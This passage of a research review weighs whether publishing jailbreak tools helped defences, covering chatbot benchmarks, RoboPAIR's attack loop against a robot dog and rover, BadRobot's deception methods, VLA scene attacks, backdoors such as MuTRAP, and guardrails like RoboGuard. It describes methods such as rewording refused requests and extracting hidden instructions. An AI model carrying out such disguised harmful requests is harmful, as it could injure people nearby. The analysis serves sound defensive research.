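The most direct evidence that public attack tools can help developers fix weaknesses, as well as measure them, is an experiment in the HarmBench paper. Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly attacked a small model with GCG, a public algorithm that searches for strings of text that get past a model's safeguards, and trained the model to refuse the attacks GCG found. Afterwards GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for two Llama 2 chat models that had previously resisted attacks well. The training also helped against every other attack in the comparison, though noticeably less against methods unlike GCG, including PAIR. The review *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as especially valuable for this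 kind of repeated safety training.

JailbreakBench shows how closely a defence can fit one attack. These are success rates against Vicuna, an open chatbot with little resistance of its own:

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Hand-written template | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 69% | 90% | 89% |
| SmoothLLM (randomly alters the prompt) | 4% | 55% | 73% | 68% |
| Perplexity filter (rejects unnatural text) | 3% | 69% | 90% | 88% |
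| Erase-and-Check (checks shortened versions) | 17% | 0% | 1% | 24% |

Two of the three defences nearly eliminated GCG but did little against the other attacks. Erase-and-Check did much better, but the test was easy because Chao and colleagues replayed prompts that had worked on the undefended model and did not let the attacker adapt to the defence. They therefore treat the results as a lower limit on what a real attacker could achieve. Robey co-wrote PAIR, JailbreakBench and SmoothLLM, so he knows both attacks and defences well but is hardly a neutral judge of whether publishing this work was worthwhile.

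By 2026 the best chatbots had become hard to jailbreak with old prompts. In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked 20 recent models without access to their internal workings, with an average success rate of 49.14%. The rate was 22.94% for GPT-5.2 and 13.44% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that leading developers have learned to block recognisable, repeatable jailbreaks. One would expect this if public examples had helped those developers.

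An attacker with the whole toolkit can try every attack and keep what works, so the best attacks matter more than the average one. Of the 35 attacks with reported results against GPT-5.2, 22 succeeded less than a fifth of the time, but the best succeeded 99% of the time. The best against Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 75%. One method that worked on GPT-5.2 97.5% of the time never worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, so someone who knows only one method may get nowhere.

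Wang and colleagues blame safety training that overfits to fixed templates and fails against attackers who adapt over several turns or use several AI agents. Their results don't fully fit this explanation, since some multi-turn attacks hardly ever worked on GPT-5.2 and the method with a 97.5% success rate needs only one message. The success rates also depend on the grading by GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. It counted an attack as successful only if the chatbot fully complied, but a fully compliant answer might not work in practice.

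PAIR has been public since October 2023, so developers have had plenty of time to prepare for it. Chao and colleagues recorded a success rate of 34% against GPT-4. In the OpenRT tests, Wang and colleagues recorded 38.5% against GPT-5.2, 72.5% against GPT-5.1 and 13% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Defences may still have improved between the two studies, because the groups used different requests and judges, and Wang and colleagues used a much newer language model to write the attacks. Whenever a better language model comes out, a user can plug it into the old attack program and get a stronger attack, with no new release of the program.

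The claim that open attacks produced better defences is best supported for the attacks that people published. Even for those attacks, publication may not have been necessary. Google improves Gemini's defences using misuse it sees on its own service, and large developers can pay people to invent jailbreaks privately. Outside academics and small companies have fewer alternatives to published attacks.

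The benefit to measurement is easier to defend. Without shared requests and a shared judge, nobody could tell whether one defence was better than another. In the JailbreakBench study, a simple rule-based judge agreed with human experts only 56% of the time, while the best judge reached 90.7%. But researchers could share requests and judges without sharing successful prompts, as MLCommons did when it published its scores and withheld its attacks. Other researchers could not then check an attack result or test a new defence against a strong, adaptive attacker. OpenRT suggests that testing against such an attacker matters most, and doing so requires attack code.

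### Evidence of misuse

Criminals want jailbroken chatbots. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an underground market in which services such as Xanthorox claim to run their own AI models but depend on jailbroken commercial ones.

The attempts on record are mostly crude. Computer Weekly reported that Google had seen a "handful" of cases in which attackers tried well-known public jailbreak prompts on Gemini. One government-backed group pasted in such prompts and added basic coding instructions. Google describes other attackers who simply posed as security researchers or as students in a hacking competition. In late 2025, the Chinese group APT31 also claimed to be doing security research.

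The attackers in these incidents used copied prompts and cover stories, and nothing links the incidents to any of the five toolkits. This evidence is thin and would probably look much the same if misuse were common. Providers see the prompts but usually not the software that produced them. PyRIT's templates came from a public website, so an attacker using one could have taken it from the website or from PyRIT. Running a toolkit against a downloaded model leaves no trace with any provider. A successful jailbreak is also less likely to attract attention than a clumsy one.

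Capable attackers may look at open jailbreak toolkits. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw someone, probably from the Chinese group APT41, repeatedly give Gemini the documentation of open-source tools and ask for explanations and examples of use. Groups that study other open-source tools this way probably look at jailbreak toolkits too.

Where a cover story is enough to get a chatbot to comply, a toolkit adds little to what an attacker could do alone. It could add more as chatbots get better at refusing simple tricks. In the OpenRT results, copied prompts already fail against the strongest models much more often than the best automated attacks do.

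### What made release cheap, and whether it carries over to robots

A company that hosts a chatbot can fix it for every user at once. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) note in *garak* that providers update models while they are in use, sometimes from one day to the next, so stored prompts become outdated. A possible example is a famous hand-written template in JailbreakBench, which worked on Vicuna 90% of the time but never on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched its models against it. However, the template also failed every time on Llama 2, which people download and run themselves, so a patch to a hosted service isn't the only possible explanation.

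Developers can fix a chatbot for all its users at once only if they host the model. They can't change a copy of Vicuna that someone has already downloaded, so a jailbreak template that works on it will keep working. The same applies to robots. The Unitree Go2 in the RoboPAIR experiments used a GPT-3.5 model hosted by OpenAI, so OpenAI could change how the robot dog responded without an update from Unitree. A model stored on the robot, such as the small VLA in Gemini Robotics 2, changes only when the robot installs a new version.

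Even where the model is hosted, its provider may not know what to repair. A request for bomb-making instructions is suspicious in any context, but whether an instruction to walk forward and stop is dangerous depends on who is standing in front of the robot. Robey and colleagues conclude that robots need their own filters, designed for physical safety. Only the robot's maker, or someone else who knows its surroundings, can supply them. The maker would also want to retest the robot after the provider changes the model, because an update that makes a chatbot more cautious could make a robot stop halfway through a task.

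Providers of hosted chatbots can also monitor for abuse and block the users responsible. After the incidents described above, Google disabled the attackers' accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen Gemini and the classifiers that screen its use. With a voice-controlled robot such as the Go2, a provider could block the owner's account, but the person who gave the command might be a passer-by who has no account.

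Chatbots cause harm mostly through text, which somebody still has to read and act on. Chao and colleagues defended their release partly by arguing that most of the information was already available through search engines. The information requested in HarmBench was harder to find. One of its authors spent ten minutes searching for answers to 20 requests from each of several collections, and found answers to about half of the requests from two older collections but to none of the HarmBench requests that came with a specific context. Attacks also succeeded more often on those requests than on the others. The search-engine defence therefore depends heavily on which requests a researcher chooses to publish.

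The argument that a jailbreak adds little because the information is already available hardly applies to robots, whose harmful output is a movement. The added risk depends on what the attacker could do without the robot. Someone close enough to talk to a robot dog could often do the same harm in person, such as kicking over a ladder, so the robot may add little. It adds more if the attacker can give orders from far away, or if the robot is stronger than a person or can go where the attacker can't. A chatbot provider can also block a jailbreak prompt after the first bad reply, usually before much has happened, whereas a robot may injure someone the first time an attack succeeds.

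Finally, chatbots are easy to test. OpenRT ran 25 attacks at a time against each model, and a judge only had to read the replies. A robot maker can use the same tools on the language model inside its product, but a judge that only reads text can't determine whether the robot could carry out the plan. For instance, PAIR often produced commands that did not exist on the robot, which is one reason Robey and colleagues had to adapt it. Robots also tend to have limited computing power and can't process many requests at once. This slows attackers and the maker's own testing equally, but an attacker needs to find only one weakness, so the maker has more testing to do.

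## RoboPAIR and RoboGuard: a robot jailbreak tool and the defence built on it

PAIR, an automated attack on chatbots, worked poorly on robots. In October 2024, Robey and four colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published RoboPAIR, a version that worked much better, and tested it on a driving model, a wheeled rover and the Unitree Go2 robot dog. In March 2025, the same five researchers published RoboGuard, a guardrail meant to stop such attacks. Other groups have since tested both, which gives some evidence of how much RoboPAIR added and whether RoboGuard depended on RoboPAIR being published.

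### How RoboPAIR works

PAIR runs three language models in a loop. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply from one (harmless) to ten (a successful jailbreak). The attacker model then uses the reply and score to write another prompt.

When used on a robot, this loop tends to find prompts that don't lead to harmful physical actions. PAIR's prompts often request information or a story, and a target that writes a story about a bomb can score highly without the robot moving. When PAIR did get the target to write code, the code often called functions the robot lacked or ignored nearby obstacles.

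Robey and colleagues changed the instructions for two of the models and added a fourth model. They gave the attacker model a list of the robot's actions with examples of harmful ones, and told the judge to look for code. The fourth model, the syntax checker, scores whether the functions in the reply exist on the robot. The search ends when the judge and the syntax checker both give a ten. If that hasn't happened after ten rounds, the team uses the best prompt so far. With four models and ten rounds, one attack takes at most 40 calls to a language model.

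*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes such attacks as requiring heavy computation and significant access to the target. Forty calls don't require much computation, but the point about access is fair. RoboPAIR works best with the robot's list of actions, and Unitree had not published one for the Go2's voice assistant. The team got the robot to recite the hidden instructions that Unitree had given its language model, which included the list. They then ran RoboPAIR against a copy of that set-up on OpenAI's service and read the resulting prompts aloud into Unitree's phone app.

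Robey's post about the work includes a translation of the hidden instructions. They give correct execution of commands priority over everything else and contain no rule against hurting people. Any refusal of a harmful request could therefore come only from the training OpenAI had given GPT-3.5, which it had built for conversation.

### What the tests measured

Dolphins, NVIDIA's driving model, produces a driving plan from a short road video and a written request. The Jackal, a research rover from Clearpath Robotics, had a planner based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and a partial map of its surroundings. Robey and colleagues chose seven harmful tasks for each system and attempted each one five times. The Dolphins tasks included driving through a crowded pedestrian crossing. The Jackal and the Go2 had the same list, which included blocking an emergency exit, entering a forbidden zone and colliding with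 a person. Two human experts checked the results.

| Successes out of 35 | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Simple rewording | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Hand-written jailbreak template | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

PAIR's score on the Go2 comes from prompts developed against GPT-3.5. The team also used GPT-4, in case the robot had a newer model than they thought, and the score fell to 13.

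The simple rewording needs no software and takes a few seconds. The researchers asked for the harmful act outright and, after a refusal, asked again without the detail that made the act harmful. This worked in 101 of 105 attempts across the three machines. Three of the four failures were in a single task, getting the Jackal to hide and watch people in a room. RoboPAIR succeeded in all 105 attempts, and Penn Engineering announced that it had needed "just days" to reach 100%.

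Robey and colleagues noticed this too, and asked whether algorithms like RoboPAIR were "even necessary". They were barely necessary for attacking these three robots, since RoboPAIR succeeded in only four more of 105 attempts than a simple rewording that anyone could try. This small difference also weakens the defensive case for the tool, because a manufacturer could have found the problem by hand in an afternoon. RoboPAIR becomes useful to attackers or defenders only when a robot can withstand simple rewordings.

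The 100% success rates also sound more alarming than what happened in the tests. Dolphins only had to write a dangerous plan, and there was no car to carry it out. The Go2 did have to move, but the bomb task only required it to walk a short way and sit down, which it would also do in response to an ordinary request. The tests show that the systems followed harmful instructions, but not how much damage an attacker could have done.

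In a more worrying Go2 result, the team got the language model to turn off obstacle avoidance, because Unitree had included that switch among the actions the model could choose. The robot dog would then walk into whatever was in front of it. Unitree could fix this by removing the switch from the list, since no prompt could then make the model use it.

### Harm that depends on the scene

Whether a request to a robot is dangerous usually depends on the situation, whereas a request for a bomb recipe is dangerous anywhere. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), Pappas, who co-wrote the RoboPAIR paper, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine if it goes into a mug but not if it goes onto someone's hand.

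The rewording worked so well because it removed the incriminating detail and left a request for an ordinary movement. The robot had received that detail a moment earlier, so a more careful model might have connected the two requests, but a real attacker would never need to mention it. Training a model to recognise harmful wording can't stop an attack that contains none, so the robot has to take account of its surroundings.

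Because the harm from a robot jailbreak depends on the robot's surroundings, a list of robot jailbreaks is also less useful to an attacker than a list of chatbot jailbreaks. Someone still has to attach a bomb to the robot dog, or wait until a person is standing where the robot could hurt them. Defenders have a similar difficulty, since the prompts don't test much unless the tester also recreates the scenes in which they would do harm.

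Three months before RoboPAIR, *BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) described three ways to attack language models that control robot arms. In all three, the attacker can only talk to the robot and doesn't know which model it uses. In a contextual jailbreak, the attacker gives the robot a villain's role to play. The safety misalignment attack exploits cases where the model declines in words but still sends the harmful command to the arm. In conceptual deception, the attacker asks for the physical steps without naming the result, so that the model doesn't detect the harm.

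Zhang and colleagues wrote 277 harmful requests for these tests because they found that existing chatbot jailbreaks mostly failed on robots, or produced threatening talk but no movement. On average, the three attacks succeeded 83%, 66% and 65% of the time, compared with 25% for direct requests. Attackers in the autumn of 2024 therefore already had three published ways to jailbreak a robot without an automated search. This is another reason to think RoboPAIR's release added little for them at the time.

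Attackers don't always need to deceive newer models either. *RoboJailBench* (2026) measured how often these models reject undisguised harmful goals. On a set of driving tasks, all five models rejected 99% or 100%. On two harder sets, Google's robot model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 rejected only 65% and 75%, and the general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash rejected 76% and 88%.

### The case for publishing

Robey and colleagues warned companies including NVIDIA, Clearpath Robotics and Unitree before publication and sent them a draft of the paper. They thanked all three for thoughtful discussions. Their disclosure statement gives no dates, so it is unclear how long the companies had to act, and no public account shows what Unitree changed as a result.

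The paper contains pseudocode for the attack, the lists of harmful tasks and examples of prompts that worked on each machine, which is enough for a competent programmer to rebuild the tool. Robey also promised "soon-to-be open-sourced code" in the post, but it is unclear whether the attack code was ever released. The defence code was released, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists a GitHub repository for RoboGuard created on 19 March 2025. Three months later, one person had bookmarked it and nobody had made a public copy to build on, though that was still early.

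Robey and colleagues gave four reasons why publishing was justified, and some have aged better than others.

RoboPAIR's developers argued that robots did not yet pose a truly catastrophic risk, because the three robots they tested lacked the awareness and reasoning to do harm without targeted prompts and specific circumstances. This was reasonable in 2024 but is less so now. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 plans tasks lasting several minutes. Driverless cars carry passengers on demand, and by mid-2026 companies making humanoids and general-purpose robot models had raised almost $19 billion, according to *the case for physical ai safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong. "Catastrophic" is also a high threshold that excludes the sort of harm most people would worry about, such as a robot pushing someone down the stairs.

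RoboPAIR still works on newer models. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents in the physical world, reports that RoboPAIR succeeded 81.11% of the time against Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in the RoboJailBench tests. Because a published method remains available as robots improve, an argument for release based on what robots could do in 2024 holds only if defences improve as quickly as robots do.

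Robey and colleagues also pointed out that their attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 required physical access. The Go2 attack would be especially hard to carry out, because the researchers spoke into the phone app that controls the robot. Somebody holding the owner's phone can already steer the robot, so a jailbreak gives them very little. A robot that takes spoken requests from anyone nearby is much easier to attack, since the attacker only has to be within earshot. The flaws in the Go2's cloud service may let an attacker in remotely, which would make the robot more dangerous, but an attacker who gains direct control of the motors that way doesn't need a jailbreak tool like RoboPAIR.

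Their third reason was that people should know about vulnerabilities as early as possible, while there is still time to develop defences. The manufacturers learned about these privately, so publication mattered mainly for everyone else. Police departments and armies were already using the Go2, and a buyer might reasonably want to know that it would obey a thinly disguised harmful request. But buyers needed only the finding, which could have been published without the pseudocode or the prompts.

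The paper has had little visible effect on the industry. In April 2026, eighteen months after it came out, Penn Engineering reported that its researchers thought efforts to align robots with human values were falling "dangerously short". Pappas said chatbots had improved substantially but robots had not. The industry may have ignored a warning it needed, or things might have been worse without the warning.

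Finally, the RoboPAIR team argued that strong attacks lead to strong defences, as they believed had happened with chatbots. RoboGuard is the obvious example for robots, and a serious attempt to solve the problem. But the same five people wrote both papers. They had the attack before anybody else and could have built the defence without publishing the attack. RoboGuard shows that knowing the attack helped them, but not that outsiders needed to know it too.

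### How RoboGuard works

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, assume that an attacker may jailbreak the planner. They check the actions it proposes and do not modify the planner itself.

Before the robot starts work, someone gives RoboGuard a description of the robot and a short list of general rules, such as not harming people and keeping emergency exits clear. As the robot moves around, it builds a map of rooms, objects and the connections between them. A separate language model, called the root of trust, uses the map to work out how the rules apply in that place. It never receives the user's request, so an attacker has no direct way to manipulate it.

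The root-of-trust model writes its conclusions in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. Suppose, to take an invented example, that the map shows an emergency exit in region 4. The model might write:

G ¬parked(region_4)

The G means "always" and the ¬ means "not", so the formula means that the robot must never be parked in region 4. Other symbols express conditions such as "eventually" or "until", and can be used to bar the robot from entering a room until a person has left it.

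In the second stage, conventional software checks the planner's proposed actions against these constraints. It turns the constraints into an automaton, a kind of flowchart that tracks which actions are still allowed after each step. If the plan would break a constraint, the software looks for one that obeys them all and stays as close as possible to what the user wanted. According to the project's web page, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2026), RoboGuard runs continually while the robot works, so the constraints can change when the map does.

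In simulation, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to 2.3%. When attackers adapted their prompts to get around RoboGuard, the rate was between 2.5% and 5.2%. In trials with a real robot, it fell from 100% to zero. Ravichandran and colleagues also report that RoboGuard did not interfere with safe tasks, which matters because a guardrail that blocked every plan would also stop all the unsafe ones.

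A rate of 2.3% is a large improvement but may not be enough for a robot that attackers can try repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 2.3% chance, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. But the attempts are unlikely to be independent. Rewording a request shouldn't help if the root-of-trust model has written the right constraint for the task, but the attack may work every time if the model has missed that constraint. An owner would therefore want to know which tasks get through as well as how many.

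RoboGuard's second stage reliably enforces whatever constraints it receives, so its guarantee keeps the robot safe only if those constraints are correct and complete. They can't cover a hazard missing from the map, such as a person the camera hasn't detected. Only someone with access to the robot's control software can install the guardrail. Robey wrote in 2024 that it was unclear how anybody could add a defence to a closed product like the Go2. The team demonstrated RoboGuard on the Jackal, a research robot whose planner they had built themselves.

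### What other groups found

Taheri, Taban and colleagues, none of whom had worked on RoboPAIR or RoboGuard, compared RoboGuard with several alternatives in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (October 2026). They took 70 harmful tasks from the RoboGuard paper and used RoboPAIR to write the attack prompts. They also used the methods in BadRobot to write 97 compound instructions, most of which hide one harmful step among legitimate ones. All the planners and defences in the main comparison used GPT-4o.

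Their own system, RuleGraph, splits an instruction into small steps and assesses each one in the context of the whole instruction. It discards the harmful steps and sets a goal based on the rest. It then makes a separate plan for each relevant safety rule and merges the plans until one satisfies every rule. An independent judge checks the plans at each stage without seeing the planner's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't get a dangerous plan approved.

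| Defence | RoboPAIR attacks that got through, of 70 | Adaptive attacks that got through, of 70 | Compound attacks that got through, of 97 | Compound instructions handled correctly, of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | not tested | 97 | 0 |
| One model judges the whole plan | 3 | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| RoboGuard | 4 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| SafePlan | 2 | 6 | 5 | 19 |
| RuleGraph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 81 |

Four failures in 70 is 5.71%, higher than the 2.3% reported in the RoboGuard paper, but with so few tasks the difference could be chance. Both evaluations found that RoboGuard stopped nearly all the attacks. Surprisingly, the simplest defence, in which a language model checks the plan and sends it back for revision, let through one attack fewer than RoboGuard, which uses formal logic. RoboGuard did better on the compound instructions, where the simple check missed 14.

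Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard to a mistake in the constraints. In one case, the instruction included leaving an oven on with its door open. The root-of-trust model wrote a rule against switching the oven off, the opposite of what safety required, and the software enforced it. An attacker who could see the constraints succeeded seven times instead of four, because the constraints showed which hazards RoboGuard had missed. Downloading RoboGuard's code alone would not reveal these constraints, which were specific to the scene.

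RoboGuard's poor score on compound instructions should be read with some caution. Taheri and colleagues attribute it to RoboGuard accepting or rejecting each instruction as a whole, but Ravichandran and colleagues describe a second stage meant to preserve as much of the user's request as safety allows. The difference may come from how Taheri's team set up RoboGuard, or the second stage may be worse at repairing plans than Ravichandran's team hoped.

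The evidence for RuleGraph's perfect record is also limited. It had no failures in 70 attempts, but its true failure rate could still be around 4%. Taheri and colleagues designed the compound instructions to expose the weakness that RuleGraph addresses, and they ran the comparison on symbolic models of buildings. RuleGraph wasn't just refusing everything, since it completed all 40 harmless instructions in a separate test. But it may revise a plan up to seven times for each rule and again at each merger, which could be slow on a robot that has to react to people.

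RoboGuard did much worse in the RoboJailBench tests with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. It reduced RoboPAIR's success rate from 81.11% to 31.11%, but conceptual deception still succeeded 94.44% of the time. RoboGuard possibly did worse because RoboJailBench includes cars and other machines quite unlike the rover in Ravichandran and colleagues' test. The high rate for conceptual deception is harder to explain, because the root-of-trust model doesn't receive the request, so the request's wording shouldn't matter. Perhaps each step in those attacks is allowed, and the constraints don't cover the combination.

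*When the World Is the Test Suite* concludes that robot defences tend to work against the attacks their designers had in mind, as happened with chatbots. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, who developed RoboGuard, seem to agree that one check isn't enough. In *Beyond alignment* (2026), they call for layered guardrails that take the robot's surroundings into account, and their proposals include explicit rules in the model's instructions, checks at several stages and training data about safety. Some protections don't depend on judging intentions. ROSClaw, a system described in the same review, compares each action with preset limits before the robot carries it out. Its developers found that some language models proposed forbidden actions up to 4.8 times as often as others, so a manufacturer can also reduce the number of forbidden actions its guardrail has to block by choosing a different model.

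### Whether the defences needed a public attack

The work by Taheri and colleagues is better evidence for publishing attacks than RoboGuard is. They did not receive the draft that was sent to companies, and they could not have run the attack without a public description of it. Their test showed that RoboGuard sometimes enforces the wrong rule, which is a concrete reason to add independent checks. A private report to three manufacturers would probably not have led to this finding.

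However, the later researchers needed less than the RoboPAIR team published. They used the method and the task list from the RoboGuard paper, and generated new prompts for a GPT-4o planner. The Go2's hidden instructions and the prompts that had worked on it in 2024 did not help with this. Robey and colleagues could have withheld both without obstructing the later work. Withholding them would have slowed an attacker with a Go2 only slightly, because a simple rewording worked almost as well.

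Defence research has also gone ahead without RoboPAIR. *RoboSafe* (2025) tested its guardrail with a role-playing jailbreak like the one in BadRobot, and the robot carried out 5.22% of the risky actions on average. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a system that rejects actions the user has no authority to request. The system blocked every unauthorised action in small live experiments. The paper still lists reproducing RoboPAIR, BadRobot and RoboGuard at full scale as future work, nearly two years after RoboPAIR came out.

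## Test harnesses for robot policies: finding failures and making attacks

RoboPAIR attacks robots whose planner writes out a plan that a guardrail can check. A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces movements directly, without writing a plan, so researchers test VLAs mainly by running them and watching what they do. Some researchers vary the scene or the instruction to find where a policy fails, while others build images, instructions or training data meant to make it fail. Publishing the first kind of work looks much safer, but the two kinds overlap.

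### Searching for scenes in which a policy fails

A policy that picks up a bowl almost every time in a standard test may miss it after someone moves a lamp. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Q-DEG, a program that searches a simulator for scenes that cause such failures. It keeps the instruction fixed and varies 25 numbers, which set the positions of the objects, camera and light and the colour and shine of surfaces. If a change spoils the task, the program repairs the scene, for instance by moving a bowl back next to the plate it should stand beside. It runs the policy four times in each scene, then proposes new scenes based on those where the policy failed most.

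A search that only counts failures tends to find many versions of the same scene. Quality-diversity methods look for a varied set of failures instead. Q-DEG sorts scenes into a grid according to the policy's internal activity at the start of a run, and favours scenes in cells where it has found few failures. It gives no credit for a scene in which all four runs fail, because Zhao and colleagues want some successful runs to train on later.

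They tested three VLAs on ten pick-and-place tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The VLAs were OpenVLA-OFT, which builds on the open-source model OpenVLA, and two models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0-FAST and π0.5. All three succeeded at least 96% of the time on the standard tasks. With 3,200 runs per model, Q-DEG found hundreds of scenes in which the models sometimes failed. A failure here only means that the robot didn't finish the task, and most of these failures would hurt nobody.

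*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) searches for scenes in which a robot causes harm. It comes from a Peking University team separate from the one that wrote BadRobot. The program first records where the robot's arm travels and where it grips during a normal run of a task. It then puts a risky object in one of those places, such as a knife on the rim of the bowl the robot has to lift, or a wine bottle beside its path. If no harm results, the program moves the object towards the point where the gripper came closest to it and tries again, up to ten times. The instruction stays harmless throughout, and the robot could still do the task safely.

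In simulation, this worked on all six VLAs that Zhang and colleagues tested:

| VLA | Attack success rate in the search | Success rate when rerunning the finished scenes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.9% | 45.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.5% | 70.5% |
| VLA-Adapter | 89.9% | 64.3% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 91.6% | 69.5% |
| π0 | 93.2% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 | 95.5% | 59.3% |

The paper's headline figure, 95.5%, is how often a developer can expect ten rounds of searching to find a problem. The finished scenes worked on the same model only 59.3% of the time in single attempts, probably because the search stops the first time the robot does the harmful thing and the robot's behaviour varies from run to run. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to how dangerous a particular scene is.

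Single-step harm, such as grabbing a knife, was easiest to cause, with an average success rate above 95%. Harm that required two events in order, such as switching on a stove and then putting a book on it, averaged 66.1%. OpenVLA was the safest policy, partly because it is the least capable. OpenVLA-OFT finishes ordinary tasks much more often (97.1% against 76.5%), so it also reaches the knife more often. More capable robots may become more dangerous in this respect unless developers train them to notice hazards as well as targets.

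Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on a real Franka arm running π0 and π0.5. They laid a knife on the object the robot had to pick up and stood cups along its route. The robot took the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials. The test was small, with ten trials for each of three simple tasks, but the result makes it unlikely that the problem comes from the simulator.

Other harnesses change the policy's instructions or input images and leave the objects alone. Karnik, Hong and colleagues introduced embodied red teaming in 2024. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a search for instructions that make a VLA fail its task. It needs no access to the model's internals. Predictive red teaming, a 2025 method from Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, uses generated image edits to look for a policy's weak points. Zhao and colleagues object that such edits don't correspond to settings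 in a physics simulator, which makes the cause of a failure harder to identify. But with edited images, nobody has to build the scene or risk breaking a robot.

### Whether the failures helped with repairs

Zhao and colleagues retrained each policy on its own successful runs in the difficult scenes, with a little of the original training data added to limit forgetting. They then tested it on scenes they had held back. Some came from Q-DEG, some from random variation around the standard scene, and some from a search that maximised failures without seeking variety. These are the success rates before and after retraining:

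| Test scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 96.8% → 89.6% | 96.2% → 93.8% | 98.4% → 95.6% |
| Random variation | 29.2% → 48.7% | 56.3% → 78.1% | 77.4% → 88.1% |
| Failure-only search | 27.9% → 29.8% | 45.8% → 75.8% | 55.0% → 58.0% |
| Q-DEG | 54.8% → 56.1% | 47.2% → 69.1% | 38.0% → 81.8% |

Retraining clearly helped OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. It helped π0-FAST much less and lowered that model's score on the standard tasks by seven points. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the robot would encounter the difficult scenes. In a test on a real arm, with 20 trials on each of two tasks, the retrained π0.5 moved to the correct bowl more consistently than the versions trained on the other two searches.

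Zhang and colleagues used RedVLA's results to train a small separate model, SimpleVLA-Guard, rather than retrain the policies. It reads π0's internal activity and stops the robot when it predicts harm. On tasks like those it had trained on, the guard cut the attack success rate from 90.9% to 31.4%. On two tasks it had never seen, the rate fell from 98.3% to 46.7%, and the robot's success at ordinary work dropped by ten points. The guard is much better than none, but it still misses nearly half the dangerous runs on a new task, which is too many for a robot working in a kitchen.

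In both projects, the people who found the failures also repaired them, as with RoboPAIR and RoboGuard. But a developer can use these failures more directly than a jailbreak, because each scene supplies training data for the policy or its guard. Reproducing the repair on a different VLA requires the scenes or the search program, since the model can't be trained on a written description of the failures.

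### Inputs and training data meant to cause failure

Zhang and colleagues compare RedVLA with twelve other attacks and test methods, nearly all for VLAs. All six that alter the camera image pixel by pixel require access to the model's internals, as does RoboGCG, which adds optimised text to the instruction. Phantom Menace, which interferes with the robot's sensors, and EVA-VLA, which changes lighting and objects, do not require that access.

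In a backdoor attack, the attacker hides a behaviour in the model during training, and a trigger sets it off later. BadVLA and DropVLA plant backdoors in VLAs while leaving ordinary performance intact. A contextual backdoor poisons the worked examples in a language model's prompt. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports that this attack caused collisions at a rate of 80% on real autonomous vehicles.

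Attackers can also put words where a robot's camera will see them. UC Santa Cruz's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026) describes CHAI, which uses generative AI to choose the wording. The researchers used it against vision-language models for driving, emergency drone landings and drone searches.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access required | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
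| RoboGCG | Instruction text | Model internals | Chosen movements on one VLA |
| FreezeVLA | Camera pixels | Model internals | Chosen movements on three VLAs |
| TRAP | A patch in the camera image | Model internals | Unsafe behaviour on three VLAs |
| Phantom Menace | Sensor readings | No internals | Failed tasks on four VLAs |
| EVA-VLA | Lighting or objects | No internals | Unsafe behaviour on four VLAs |
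| BadVLA, DropVLA | Training | Influence over training | Chosen behaviour when the trigger appears |
| Contextual backdoor | Examples in the prompt | Influence over those examples | 80% collision rate on real vehicles |
| CHAI | Text in the camera's view | A place to show the text | Manipulated driving and drone models |

Needing a model's internals is a serious obstacle to attacking a secret commercial policy, but anyone can download the internals of a model with public weights.

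EVA-VLA could also go in the first group of harnesses, since it searches for ordinary lighting and object placements that disrupt a robot. Zhang and colleagues list RedVLA in the same comparison as the attacks and give its goal as "unsafe behaviour". RedVLA and Q-DEG differ mainly in whether they score harm or unfinished tasks, and a programmer can change which one a harness scores.

### A backdoor and a defence from the same laboratory

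In October 2026, a group at Binghamton University presented an attack called MuTRAP and a defence called PROTEA at IROS, a large robotics conference. DeGeurin (2026) reported them as a pair in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, but the attack had been public since April 2025, nine months before the defence.

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel et al., 2025) targets LLM planners, not vision-language-action models (VLAs). Many robots send requests to a general-purpose language model on a server, along with a soft prompt, a short block of learned numbers that adapts the model to that robot's work. *MuTRAP* hides a backdoor in the soft prompt, so the attacker needs no access to the server or the robot's hardware. The attacker must, however, supply the training data or control the training, and later get a trigger word into a request.

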